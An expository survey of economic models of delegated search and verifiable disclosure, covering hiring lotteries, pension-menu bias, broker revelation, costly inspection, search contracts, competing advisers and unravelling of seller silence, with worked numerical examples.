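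Kartik and colleagues show that a falling density is enough to make the full menu best for any proposer that is not risk-loving. They also give conditions under which the best menu is a range from some minimum up to 1. A more risk-averse proposer offers a wider range to avoid a veto. The range is narrower when the other side is more likely to agree with the proposer, which is the opposite of the ally principle, because the proposer is compromising to avoid a veto and has no use for the other side's expertise. Under the same conditions, the proposer gains nothing by offering lotteries, such as a judicial nominee whose views are hard to predict.

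A long shortlist is therefore weak evidence that a university randomises. The university's choices from the list would be better evidence. A university choosing from a volunteered shortlist always hires its own favourite, but one following the rule that minimises worst-case regret sometimes hires a candidate it likes less than another on the list. Guo and Shmaya propose testing this prediction.

### Keeping to the lottery

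That prediction also shows why the university must commit to the rule. Without that commitment, it would hire S from a list containing both, so the department would list only N.

Under the lottery, the university must sometimes act against its own interest once it sees the list, either by leaving the post empty when N is acceptable or by hiring N when S is listed. If it can leave the post empty but cannot pass over S for N, listing S earns the department at most 2. The university can then accept a lone N at most a quarter of the time if it wants the department to list S, and its largest regret goes back up from 2 to 3. Guo and Shmaya prove more generally that a university that cannot pass over a better listed candidate for a worse one cannot reduce its worst-case regret by allowing a list.

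The promise would also be hard for outsiders to check, because one refusal looks the same whether it came from a lottery or a change of mind. Guo and Shmaya reply that a principal can build a reputation across many decisions, which need not involve the same agent or similar projects. That could take a while, since a department would need to see about 50 decisions to distinguish an acceptance rate of 50 percent from one of 70 percent with the usual statistical confidence. A public draw would be easier to check, but the university would still have to turn S away when N won.

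A practical example comes from Marc Ross's 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers. An employee knows several ways to save energy at a heater but can advocate only one. Division headquarters decides on projects costing under $1 million, while a corporate committee decides on those between $1 million and $10 million. To get through the committee, a project needs enthusiastic support from several managers, who rarely give it to projects that only cut costs. The employee therefore proposes a small project, which division headquarters can approve.

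The larger project's lower chance of approval resembles the rule for a single proposal, and it discourages employees from proposing projects just because they are large. But approval is uncertain because it depends on the managers' enthusiasm, not because anyone has committed to a lottery. The list rule also requires the firm to commit to passing over a better option on a list, which the example does not show because the employee proposes only one project.

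## Financial advisers: unknown options, costly checks, pay and competition

Workers with a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that a US employer sponsors, choose from a list drawn up by others, much as the university in the hiring example picks from the department's list. They can divide their savings as they like among the funds on the plan's menu, but the employer chooses those funds with help from the company that runs the plan. That company is often a mutual fund company with its own funds to sell. By 2014 these accounts held $4.6 trillion, and mutual funds managed about half of it.

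### Evidence from pension menus

Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2016), in *It Pays to Set the Menu*, tested whether mutual fund companies favour their own funds. They hand-collected the 1998–2009 menus of 2,494 plans from regulatory filings. Only plans that offer shares in the employer's own company have to make these filings, so the sample covers listed companies. About 76 percent of the plans had a trustee tied to a mutual fund company.

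The trustee's funds might be better than others, so counting whose funds stay on the menu would prove little. But most menus also include other companies' funds, so the same fund is often the trustee's own on one menu and an outsider's on another. This let Pool and colleagues compare how plans treated the same fund in both roles. The table shows how often plans dropped funds each year, with the funds ranked by their returns over the previous three years. The figures cover all funds, but the pattern is similar for those that appeared in both roles at once.

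| Fund's past performance | Trustee's own funds dropped | Other companies' funds dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 13.7% | 25.5% |
| Average over all tenths | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Highest tenth | about 15% | about 15% |

Plans dropped the trustee's worst funds no more often than its average ones. When a plan dropped one of the trustee's funds, it added another of the trustee's funds in the same year 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 43.2 percent for other companies. Past returns also mattered less when plans added the trustee's funds. Plans were three times as likely to add a trustee fund from the top tenth of past returns as one from the bottom tenth, but about nine times as likely for outside funds.

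Savers could have undone the bias by avoiding the trustee's weak funds, but they did not. *Are 401(k) Investment Menus Set Solely for Plan Participants?* (Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu, 2015) reports that inflows were 27 percent higher for the trustee's funds than for others. Excluding flows caused by menu changes, the difference was only 8 percent. Among the trustee's below-average funds, a ten-point fall in performance rank reduced inflows by only about 1 percent.

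The trustee's own funds in the lowest tenth that stayed on the menu trailed by almost 4 percent over the following year, after adjusting for risk and investment style. The trustee therefore does not appear to have kept them because it knew they would recover. Outside funds that plans kept despite equally poor records trailed by about 1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A saver with the sample's average balance of $42,107 and 7 percent of it in one of the trustee's worst funds would have lost about $117 in a year.

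This is good evidence that the trustees steered savers, but the harm was concentrated in the worst funds. On average, the trustees' own funds had lower fees than the outside funds and earned about what their risk would predict. The bias also narrowed over time. From 2007 to 2009, the last years in the data, trustees favoured their own funds only when those funds had performed poorly.

Unlike in the delegation models, the employer sets the rules here but the employees bear the consequences of the choice. US law requires those who manage a plan to act solely in the interest of its members. But Pool and colleagues point out that an employer may pay less for administration if it lets the trustee favour the trustee's own funds, provided the employees do not notice. The bias was not significantly smaller in large plans than in small ones, even though large employers should have more power to insist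 on a better menu.

### When the client cannot name what is missing

An employer could look up the rival funds, but a broker's client may not know what to look for. The rules in the earlier sections all require the principal to know something about the options it cannot see, even if only the most that one could be worth. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont 2024) studies a client who does not know even that maximum.

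In his example, a client chooses among three assets, alpha, beta and gamma. Their value to the client depends on whether the exchange rate turns out good or bad, which are equally likely. The broker cares only about her commission.

| Asset | Client's payoff, good rate | Client's payoff, bad rate | Broker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Gamma | 2 | 0 | 4 |

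At first, the client does not realise that the exchange rate matters. He knows only that the assets are worth 2, 3 and 1 to him on average, so he chooses beta, which gives him 3 and the broker 2. The broker could explain the exchange rate, and the client could then write a contract that names a different asset for each case.

| Contract | Client's average payoff | Broker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
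| Beta in both cases | 3 | 2 |
| Alpha if the rate is good, beta if bad | 5 | 1 |
| Gamma if the rate is good, beta if bad | 4 | 3 |
| Gamma in both cases | 1 | 4 |

Once he understood, the client would choose alpha for the good rate and beta for the bad one. That would cut the broker's payoff from 2 to 1, so she says nothing. Both lose by her silence, because gamma for the good rate and beta for the bad one would move them from (3, 2) to (4, 3). (Piermont's text pairs the assets differently, but this is the contract that follows from his payoff tables.)

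Piermont solves this by giving the broker a veto. The client first commits to the best contract he can write, which here is beta in both cases. The broker may then reveal something, and the client may propose a new contract, which replaces the old one only if the broker agrees. The process ends when she refuses a proposal or has nothing new to reveal. Because she can always keep the old contract, revealing the exchange rate cannot hurt her. The client then has to choose the best contract for himself among those that give her at least 2, which is gamma if the rate is good and beta if it is bad.

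The broker can still gain by revealing things slowly. Suppose the client is also unaware of beta at the start. He chooses alpha, which gives him 2 and the broker nothing. If the broker reveals beta and the exchange rate together, the client proposes alpha for the good rate and beta for the bad one, and she accepts because this gives her 1 rather than nothing. But she can instead reveal beta first and the exchange rate a round later. After she reveals beta, the client proposes it in both cases, which guarantees her 2 from then on. When she reveals the exchange rate, he has to offer her at least that much. She ends up with 3 instead of the 1 she would get by revealing both together, and he gets 4 instead of 5.

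The client could try to prevent this by not improving the contract when he learns of beta. If he kept alpha in both cases, the broker's veto would protect a payoff of zero, and he could still get 5 after learning about the exchange rate. But if she has nothing more to reveal, he gets 2 when he could have had 3. Piermont proves that a client who wants to maximize his worst-case payoff should ignore the future and propose, in each round, whatever is best for him given what he knows. This rule is easy to follow because he doesn't have to guess what the broker is still hiding.

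A client who knew that a contract worth 5 was possible would not need to give the broker a veto. He could refuse anything worth less, and if she earned nothing without a deal, she would reveal everything and take her 1. The client loses the difference between 5 and 4 because he does not know how much he could ask for.

Piermont also proves that every scheme that induces full voluntary disclosure is equivalent to a procedure of this kind. So if the client cannot credibly give the broker a veto, no scheme will get the broker to reveal everything. In his example, a politician drafting a law is unlikely to let a scientific adviser block each new draft. A signed contract that neither side can change alone makes a veto more credible. But when the contract ends, a client who has learned about the exchange rate might be able to use the idea with another broker.

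The result also requires that the broker know every contract the client knows. If each knows of contracts the other doesn't, there is in general no way to get both to reveal everything and then choose an efficient contract. The client must also be able to judge a contract correctly once the broker has described it.

### Paying to check the adviser's claims

In practice the client may have to pay to find out whether the adviser's description is true. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* studies a client who knows what the options are and the distribution of each one's value. The adviser sees the actual values but may lie about them. The client can check any option at a known cost, or take one without checking it.

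Suppose there are a hundred funds. Each is worth 100 to the client with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing, and checking a fund costs 1. On his own, the client's best option is to pick a fund without checking it, which is worth 1 on average, because a check costs as much as he can expect to gain from it. With an adviser, he can ask for the name of one fund, check it, and accept it only if it is worth 100. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one fund is good. In that case the client gets 99 after paying for the check, so he gets about 63 on average. The adviser gains nothing by lying, because a bad fund would fail the check.

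Suppose instead that each fund is worth either 9 or 11, with equal probability, and that a check costs 11. A client who insists on checking the adviser's proposal at best breaks even. He would get 10 on average by picking a fund without checking.

So neither method is safe on its own, and the client should work out in advance which will yield more. When consulting the adviser is free, the better of the two yields at least a third of what the best possible plan would, however complicated that plan is. The benchmark allows for an adviser whose preferences make the client's problem as hard as possible.

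To see where the three comes from, let A be the highest average value of any single option. Let B be the average, over all possible outcomes, of the highest value any option has after subtracting its own checking cost, or zero if every option would lose money. Under any plan, the client may check at least one option that costs at least as much to check as the one he takes. His payoff is then at most the value of the option he takes minus its own checking cost, so this case contributes at most B to his average payoff. Otherwise, an adviser with suitable tastes can respond in a way that tells him nothing about the value of the option he takes, so this case contributes at most A. No plan can therefore guarantee more than A + B.

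The client gets A if he picks an option without checking it. If he asks for a proposal and checks it, the single-searcher guarantee gives him at least B/2, provided he sets the threshold on values net of checking costs. Let M be the larger of these two payoffs. Then A is at most M and B is at most 2M, so the best plan yields at most 3M. No factor smaller than three holds in general for this pair of methods, but the factor falls to two when every option costs the same to check.

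The comparison is with the best plan available to a client who has to pay for checks, so it doesn't show how close he gets to the first best. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that no rule can guarantee a fixed fraction of the first best. If a check in the hundred-fund example cost 100, the client could count on no more than 1, while the first best would still be 63. When advisers charge a fee, the client must also decide whether to consult one, since he may do better without. Guarantees of the same kind exist when the fee is high or when it is low.

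Checking a fund mostly took pension savers' own time, since funds publish their returns. They still moved very little money out of the trustee's weak funds, which suggests that few of them checked.

### Paying the adviser by results

The client could give the adviser a share in the results of her work instead of checking it. A threshold was cheaper than payment in the opening example, but the agent there had already found the candidates. An agent who must pay for the search herself needs some reward, and the form of the reward affects what she looks for.

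Durandard, Vaidya and Xu (2025), in *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, consider a funder who pays a searcher according to the prize she delivers. Her pay can never be negative. She can investigate as many projects as she likes, at her own cost, and then deliver one prize. The funder cannot observe her search and knows of only one project she could try. He wants the contract that gives him the highest worst-case payoff across all the other projects she might have.

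Suppose the known project costs the searcher 20 to investigate and yields a prize of 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. After the cost of investigating, it generates 50 − 20 = 30 on average. No contract can guarantee the funder more than 30, because the searcher may have no other project.

The obvious contract gives her 40 percent of any prize. The known project then pays her 20 on average, just enough to cover her cost, and the funder gets 30. But if she also has a safe project that yields 10 for no effort, she can collect 4 from that. Investigating the known project would then give her an even chance of raising her pay from 4 to 40, an average gain of 18 for a cost of 20. So she settles for the safe project, and the funder gets 6. If the safe project yielded 1, she would still settle for it, and he would get 0.60.

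A larger share makes her more willing to continue but leaves less for the funder. A share of about 63 percent gives the funder his highest guaranteed payoff, which is only 13.5.

The funder does much better if he keeps the first 60 of any prize and lets the searcher have everything above that. Economists call this a debt contract, because it works as if she owed him 60. Half the time, the known project now pays her 40 and him 60. That again just covers her cost on average, and gives him an average of 30. A safe prize of 10 pays her nothing, so she has no reason to stop there. She will stop early only if she has found a prize above 60, in which case the funder collects the full 60. Whatever other projects she has, he averages at least 30.

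| Searcher's pay | Funder's payoff, known project only | Funder's payoff, safe prize of 10 as well | Funder's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the prize | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| 63% of the prize | 18.4 | 20.2 | 13.5 |
| Everything above 60 | 30 | 35 | 30 |

At a debt of exactly 60, the searcher is indifferent about trying the known project, and by assumption she does what the funder prefers. A debt of 59 would make her strictly prefer to try it and would cost the funder only 0.50 in the worst case.

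The debt of 60 equals the priority that Weitzman's rule would give the known project, 100 − 20/0.5. At that level, the average amount by which the prize exceeds the debt just covers the cost of the search. A searcher whose pay starts at 60 therefore compares stopping with continuing in the same way as someone who owned the whole prize. Someone who receives a fixed share bears the full cost of each investigation but gets only part of the improvement, so she stops too soon.

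Durandard and colleagues show that every contract with the best worst case for the funder resembles debt, because it pays the searcher nothing until the prize passes some minimum. How they should split the prize above that minimum depends on the setting. If the searcher can try the same project repeatedly, the funder should let her keep everything above the minimum. If she dislikes risk, he should cap her earnings. If he also has to put in effort that she cannot observe, he should keep a share of the excess.

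Debt encourages borrowers to gamble with the lender's money, which finance theorists often criticise, but such gambling does no harm in this model. The searcher can always hand over the best prize she has found so far, so a failed gamble wastes only her own effort. That assumption fits research funding or the search for a start-up to buy, but it fits pension savings badly because a gamble there puts the client's existing money at risk.

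The searcher in the model also cares only about her pay from the funder and her costs, but an adviser may earn commissions too. Suppose the safe project, with its prize of 10, also brings the searcher a commission of 5 from someone else. She can take the 5 now, or try the known project first and get 40 half the time and 5 otherwise, which averages 2.5 after the cost of the search. So she hands over the safe prize, and the funder gets 10 instead of the 30 he thought he had secured. To restore her incentive to try the known project, he would have to know about the commission and lower the debt to 55, which would reduce his payoff from the known project alone to 27.5.

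### Rival advisers

A client with several advisers can make them compete. In *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, each adviser has her own candidates and proposes one. The client takes the proposal he likes best, and only the adviser who made it gains anything.

The adviser in the opening example has three candidates, worth (9, 1), (6, 5) and (2, 8), with the client's value first. With no rival and no threshold to meet, she proposes the third. If she knows that a rival's only candidate is worth 5 to the client, she has to offer the client more than 5, so she proposes the second and the client gets 6. If the rival's candidate were worth 7, she would have to propose the first, and the client would get 9.

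In general, when the advisers can see each other's candidates, the client gets a candidate at least as good as the second-best adviser's best one. He doesn't need to set a threshold or know the distribution. He should settle ties by a fixed rule, because if he tossed a coin, two advisers might both propose something poor and accept an even chance of winning.

This can bring the client close to the first best when the advisers are equally able. If two advisers each draw ten candidates, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lower of their two best candidates is worth 0.87 on average, and the best of all twenty is worth 0.95.

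Competition constrains an adviser much less when that adviser is far better than the rest. If the rival's best candidate is worth 1, the adviser in the example goes back to proposing (2, 8). Rivals must also be able to reach the client. On average, a pension plan could have added about 8,000 outside funds and 82 of the trustee's own, but the outside companies could not put their funds on the menu themselves.

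The client may also do badly if the advisers cannot see each other's candidates. Suppose the rival's only candidate is worth 5 to the client with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, and the first adviser knows only these odds. If she proposes (6, 5), worth 6 to the client and 5 to herself, she wins for certain. If she proposes (2, 8), she wins 70 percent of the time and gets 5.6 on average, so she takes the risk. The client then gets 2.9 on average, compared with 3.2 if the first adviser could see the rival's candidate.

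The loss can be much larger when the advisers' interests are strongly opposed to the client's. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* constructs cases in which each adviser proposes the candidate that is worst for the client, because she values even a small chance of winning with it more than a near-certain win with one that is better for the client. With two advisers and ten draws each, the client then gets only 0.13.

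The client's prospects are better if the advisers' tastes are unrelated to his. With evenly spread values, the advisers can all propose the client's favourite, which gives him the first best. When there are many advisers, none could gain more than about 0.39 by doing something else. But a candidate is worth at most 1 to an adviser, so a gain of 0.39 could be a strong temptation.

### What a threshold adds

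A client who knows the distribution can protect himself against hidden information by combining competition among advisers with a threshold. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, Bechtel and Dughmi (2024) assume that k advisers have equivalent sets of options and are all hostile. Each adviser proposes the worst option that still has some chance of winning.

The client sets one threshold t for everyone, chosen so that any given adviser has nothing above it with probability p. At least one adviser has an acceptable candidate with probability 1 − pᵏ, and the client then gets at least t. Now consider the adviser who holds the best candidate of all. With probability at least p, none of her other candidates is acceptable. She then has nothing to hide the best one behind, and the client gets its full value. If the first best is F, his average payoff is therefore at least

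(1 − pᵏ)t + p(F − t).

Choosing p so that 1 − pᵏ = p cancels the terms in t and guarantees the client at least pF. With one adviser, p = 1/2, which gives the familiar guarantee of F/2.

The next table compares this guarantee with what the client gets without a threshold when the advisers can see each other's candidates. The last two columns assume ten evenly spread draws per adviser.

| Advisers | Share of first best that a threshold guarantees | Least the client gets with no threshold and visible rivals | First best |
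|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The guarantee holds for every distribution, so it understates what the client gets in easy cases like this one. With two hostile advisers and ten draws each, a threshold of 0.83 gives the client 0.89, even if neither adviser knows what the other has. As the number of advisers k grows, the guaranteed share approaches 1, with a shortfall of roughly (ln k)/k. Bechtel and Dughmi prove that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than 1/k and leave open the exact rate between these bounds.

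Symmetry is essential here as well. If a single adviser may hold everything of value, the guarantee returns to one half, however many others there are. But the advisers can end up with unequal options, because the guarantee for symmetric advisers also holds when the options in a known pool are distributed among them at random.

Bechtel and Dughmi conclude that the client benefits mostly because there are more candidates and no adviser controls all of them, rather than because the advisers compete. Their hostile advisers do not try to outbid each other. They also show that self-interested advisers can behave in the same way, if each gains so much more from the candidates the client likes least that a small chance of winning with one is worth taking. In the example, a single hostile adviser with twenty draws would leave the client with 0.86 under the best threshold, up from 0.78 with ten draws.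 Splitting the twenty draws between two advisers raises this only to 0.89.

In both papers, each adviser acts for herself, and Bechtel and Dughmi explicitly rule out collusion. Two advisers who shared their gains would act like one adviser with twenty candidates. If both were hostile, a client with a threshold of 0.83 would get 0.85 instead of 0.89. A client who relied on competition alone would get the worst of the twenty candidates, worth 0.05 on average, instead of the 0.87 or more he had expected.

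## Product quality: what a seller's silence reveals

A client who has only one adviser, and no rule to hold her to, can still draw conclusions from what she leaves out. Economists who study persuasion with verifiable evidence ask how well this protects him. In their standard case, the agent is a seller who knows a product's quality and can either prove it or stay silent. The principal is a buyer who pays whatever he then thinks the product is worth.

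### Why silence looks bad

Grossman uses the example of a box of apples. Buyers can see from its size that it holds between 0 and 100, and they know the seller has counted the apples. The seller may label the box with the exact number or with a vague but true statement such as "at least three", or leave it unlabeled.

Suppose buyers assume that an unlabelled box holds 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 would then label the box, so unlabelled boxes would hold about 25 on average. Once buyers realised this, sellers with more than 25 would label theirs too, and the average would fall again. This stops only when buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. A vague label doesn't help the seller either. "At least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven".

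Milgrom's short proof covers any kind of truthful report. A seller can always prove the exact quality, so he will never make a report that leaves the buyer's estimate below the truth. A buyer who reasons correctly makes estimates that are right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. The seller therefore cannot steer the buyer, even if he is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

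For this unravelling to happen, the seller must have evidence and be able to show it for free. Buyers must know both and assume the worst when he shows nothing. The seller must also gain from every small improvement in buyers' opinion of the product, as he does when the price rises with it.

When quality is too hard to prove, the seller may be able to guarantee a result instead. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to the buyer if it works and 40 if it breaks down. A reliable make breaks down 10 percent of the time and an unreliable one 50 percent. With a warranty that pays 60 for a breakdown, either make is worth 100 to the buyer, so he needn't know which he is getting. At a price of 100, a reliable seller keeps 94 after average payouts and an unreliable one keeps 70.

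If a seller asks for 80 and offers no warranty, the buyer infers that the machine is worth 70 on average and refuses, because only an unreliable seller would gain from such an offer. Grossman proves that a monopolist will offer a full warranty if buyers dislike risk and cannot affect the chance of a breakdown. He was surprised that warranties were not more common, noting that he could not buy theft insurance from the seller of a burglar alarm.

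### When disclosure costs money

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the price equals the quality buyers expect. If proving quality costs the seller c and sellers below some cutoff t stay silent, a silent seller gets t/2, the average quality of silent sellers. A seller at the cutoff must be indifferent between proving quality and staying silent, so t − c = t/2 and the cutoff is 2c. When proof costs 0.1, sellers hide any quality below 0.2.

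Robert Verrecchia introduced a model of this kind in 1983. *Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021) extends the idea to a manager facing investors who have their own information. If investors know that the manager is informed, he again discloses only sufficiently good news. More public information can make him more likely to disclose.

In the simple example, sellers as a group gain nothing from paying for proof. The average price is 0.5 whatever they disclose, because buyers are right on average, yet 80 percent of sellers spend 0.1 each on proof. Sellers would be better off by 0.08 on average if nobody could prove quality. Each good seller pays because buyers would otherwise group him with the bad sellers who stay silent.

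### When the seller may have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but not the firm's future earnings. He argued that investors may not know whether a manager has any information to publish, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

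Suppose the seller has evidence of quality with probability q, and cannot prove that he has none. Quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If sellers with evidence hide any quality below t, a silent seller is one of two kinds. With probability 1 − q he has no evidence, and his product is worth 1/2 on average. With probability qt he is hiding evidence, and his product is worth t/2 on average. The price after silence is therefore

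[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / (1 − q + qt).

A seller at the cutoff gets t if he discloses, so the price after silence must also be t. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0,

and the solution is t = √(1 − q)/(1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance of having evidence, q | Seller hides quality below | Chance that the seller is silent | Share of silent sellers hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
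| 0.10 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even a little doubt about whether a seller has evidence protects many bad sellers. When 99 percent of sellers have evidence, 9 percent of all sellers withhold it, and buyers can't distinguish them from the 1 percent who have none.

Buyers still pay the right price on average, so sellers with good products and no proof lose out. When q is 0.5, a product worth 0.9 sells for 0.41 if its seller has no evidence, the same price as a product worth 0.1 whose seller keeps quiet. Like a competition authority reviewing a merger, the buyer can't check that something is missing. The problem is worse when the seller has many results and can choose which to show, as a drug company can.

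### Do people distrust silence enough?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. A sender learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Both players knew that the sender always had evidence and could show it for free, so unravelling could fail only because of how the players reasoned.

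If receivers guessed 1 when a sender stayed silent, no sender would gain by hiding a number. If they guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, senders with a 1 or a 2 would gain by staying silent.

Senders in the experiment disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' guesses also followed their stated beliefs, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so the senders were mostly responding sensibly. Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. It is therefore a greater concern for someone buying a furnace, who may buy only two or three in his life, than for a company that orders the same parts every month.

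A minority of credulous buyers can protect bad sellers even when everyone else reasons correctly. Suppose all sellers have evidence of their product's quality, and the price is the average of buyers' valuations. Sellers stay silent if their quality is below a cutoff t. A share n of buyers always value an undisclosed product at 0.5, and the rest correctly value it at t/2, the average quality among silent sellers. The cutoff then satisfies t = 0.5n + (1 − n)t/2, so t = n/(1 + n). If a quarter of buyers are credulous, sellers hide any quality below 0.20. The hidden products are worth 0.10 on average, so credulous buyers overvalue them by an average of 0.40. If half of buyers are credulous, the cutoff rises to 0.33.

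This is an argument for requiring sellers to disclose. Grossman concluded that such a law is unnecessary when disclosure is free, but he assumed that buyers are fully rational. He also warned that under a broad law, sellers who fear lawsuits may publish so much that buyers can't find what matters. He thought a disclosure law would be more useful where buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house.

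The best-known field study of mandatory disclosure concerns restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows, and in 2003 Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that this finding did not hold up with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced. The same test showed the same apparent improvement in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

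The absence of a health effect is consistent with unravelling, because the law should have changed little if restaurants had already been revealing their hygiene voluntarily. It is equally consistent with grades that measure the wrong things. Jin and Leslie also found that diners became more responsive to differences in hygiene after 1998, which suggests that they learned something new from the cards.

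### When the buyer can only say yes or no

Even a fully rational buyer may learn little if he can only choose whether to buy one unit. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that the classic argument assumes a buyer who responds to every improvement in his opinion of the product, for instance by buying a little more. Without that response, the seller of a very good product may not mind if the buyer thinks it is mediocre, as long as he still buys it.

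Suppose the price is fixed at 0.6, quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the buyer buys if he expects quality of at least 0.6. If every seller proves his quality, 40 percent of them make a sale. If instead every seller above 0.2 states only that his quality is at least 0.2, the average quality among them is 0.6, so the buyer is just willing to buy and 80 percent of sellers make a sale. A seller with a quality of 0.9 has no reason to prove it, because he sells his one unit at the same price either way.

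| What sellers report | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 40% | 0.08 |
| "At least 0.2", if true | 80% | 0 |

The buyer makes no mistake here. The seller has chosen the vague claim so that the buyer's gains from good purchases exactly offset his losses from bad ones.

The seller could do no better by committing to a disclosure policy before learning the quality. Titova and Zhang show that this is true in general when the buyer has two choices and quality can vary continuously, because the seller can get the best payoff available under commitment just by withholding detail. They also show that an outcome can arise without commitment only if every seller does at least as well as he would by proving his quality, and the buyer's choices are best for the buyer given what he can infer. These two conditions are also sufficient whenever quality alone determines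 what the buyer does.

With only a few possible qualities, vagueness may not help the seller. Suppose 30 percent of products are good and the rest are bad, and the buyer purchases if the chance of a good one is at least half. A seller who could commit to a random policy would recommend every good product and three sevenths of the bad ones, and would sell 60 percent of the time. Without commitment, a seller who knows his product is bad will always make the vague claim if it brings any chance of a sale. The chance that a product with a vague claim is good then falls below half, so the buyer purchases only products shown to be good, which are 30 percent of the total.

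The example with continuous quality also has an equilibrium that is better for the buyer. If sellers expect him to treat "at least 0.2" as exactly 0.2, every seller with quality above 0.6 will prove it. The theory does not determine which of the two equilibria a market will reach. A buyer who could commit to ignoring vague claims would choose the better equilibrium, and his commitment would serve the same purpose as the threshold rules in delegated search.

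### Choosing what will look good

In the examples so far, the seller's product is already fixed. But expecting to control the evidence may change which product or project an agent chooses. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, study an agent who picks a project without being observed. As in Dye's model, he later receives proof of its outcome with some probability. If he does, he decides whether to show it. Their examples include a company manager whose pay depends partly on the share price before the results are in, and a politician whose policies are still unfinished at election time.

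Suppose a manager cares only about the early share price, which investors set equal to the outcome they expect. A safe project yields 4 for certain. A risky one yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, so it averages 3. The manager has a one-in-four chance of obtaining proof of the outcome.

If investors expect the manager to choose the safe project, the price stays at 4 when he says nothing. He can then secretly choose the risky one. Three times in four he has no proof, and the price is 4. Otherwise he either shows a 6 and gets 6 or hides a 0 and gets 4, for an average of 5. His expected price is therefore 4.25, more than the 4 he would get from the safe project.

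Investors can work this out, so they do not expect him to choose the safe project. In the only equilibrium, the manager chooses the risky project and the share price averages 3. He loses 1 on average even though he deceives nobody. He would be better off if he could commit to never disclosing, or if results came out regardless of his wishes. When the chance of proof is above one half, he chooses between the projects at random.

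The bias arises because the manager can always stay silent. If the price after silence is s, proof of an outcome x is worth the larger of x and s to him. Very good outcomes therefore raise his payoff, while any outcome below s leaves him with s, however bad it is. Between two projects with the same average outcome, he prefers the riskier one whenever the difference in risk affects his expected payoff. He also prefers a project that is more likely to give him proof over an otherwise identical one.

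Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that when only the agent can obtain evidence and outcomes cannot be negative, he gets at least half the first best, which is the highest average outcome of any project. He may get little more than half. Suppose a risky project pays 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1 on average, and the agent obtains evidence one time in ten. In one equilibrium, he chooses this project over a safe one worth 1.89.

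Giving the manager a stake in the true outcome raises this guarantee. If he places weight α on the outcome and 1 − α on investors' beliefs, he gets at least (1 + √α)/2 of the first best, whatever his chance of obtaining proof. With α = 1/4, he gets at least 75 percent of the first best. But this is a bound on the worst case, and in some examples a larger stake makes the equilibrium worse.

### A challenger with opposed interests

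A politician's opponent may also have evidence, and will want to reveal failures and keep quiet about successes. This makes the politician too cautious if only the opponent can obtain evidence.

Suppose a safe policy yields 4 and a risky one yields either 0 or 10, averaging 5. The politician cares only about what voters believe, and the opponent has an even chance of obtaining proof of the outcome. If voters expect the safe policy, a politician who secretly tries the risky one gets no credit for a 10, because the opponent hides it. If the outcome is 0, the opponent exposes it half the time. The politician's average payoff therefore falls from 4 to 3, so he keeps to the safe policy. In general, a politician who gives no weight to the true outcome may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the first best.

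The two biases cancel exactly when both sides are equally likely to have evidence. Suppose the manager from the earlier example, who chooses between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 6, now faces a rival who is as likely as he is to obtain proof. If investors expect the safe project and he secretly chooses the risky one, he gains 2 when only he can prove a 6 and loses 4 when only the rival can prove a 0. These two events are equally likely. When both have proof, investors learn the outcome, and the risky project is worth 3 on average. The manager therefore chooses the safe project.

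The larger of x and s plus the smaller of x and s equals x + s. An agent who is equally likely to receive either payoff therefore cares only about the average of x, so he chooses the project with the highest average outcome. If the two sides have unequal access to evidence, the guarantee improves as the less informed side becomes better informed. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that a free press may help keep access balanced between an incumbent and a challenger.

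A rival who always has evidence does not guarantee that the manager chooses the better project. Suppose investors expect a modest project that is equally likely to yield 1 or 3. If the rival shows nothing, they conclude that the outcome was 3, the result he would least like to reveal. If the manager instead chose a project equally likely to yield 0 or 100, the rival would reveal a 0 and hide a 100. Investors would mistake the hidden 100 for a 3, so the manager would get 1.5 on average instead of 2. He may therefore stay with a project worth 2 on average when he could have chosen one worth 50. Choosing the better project is also an equilibrium, but only if investors already expect it.

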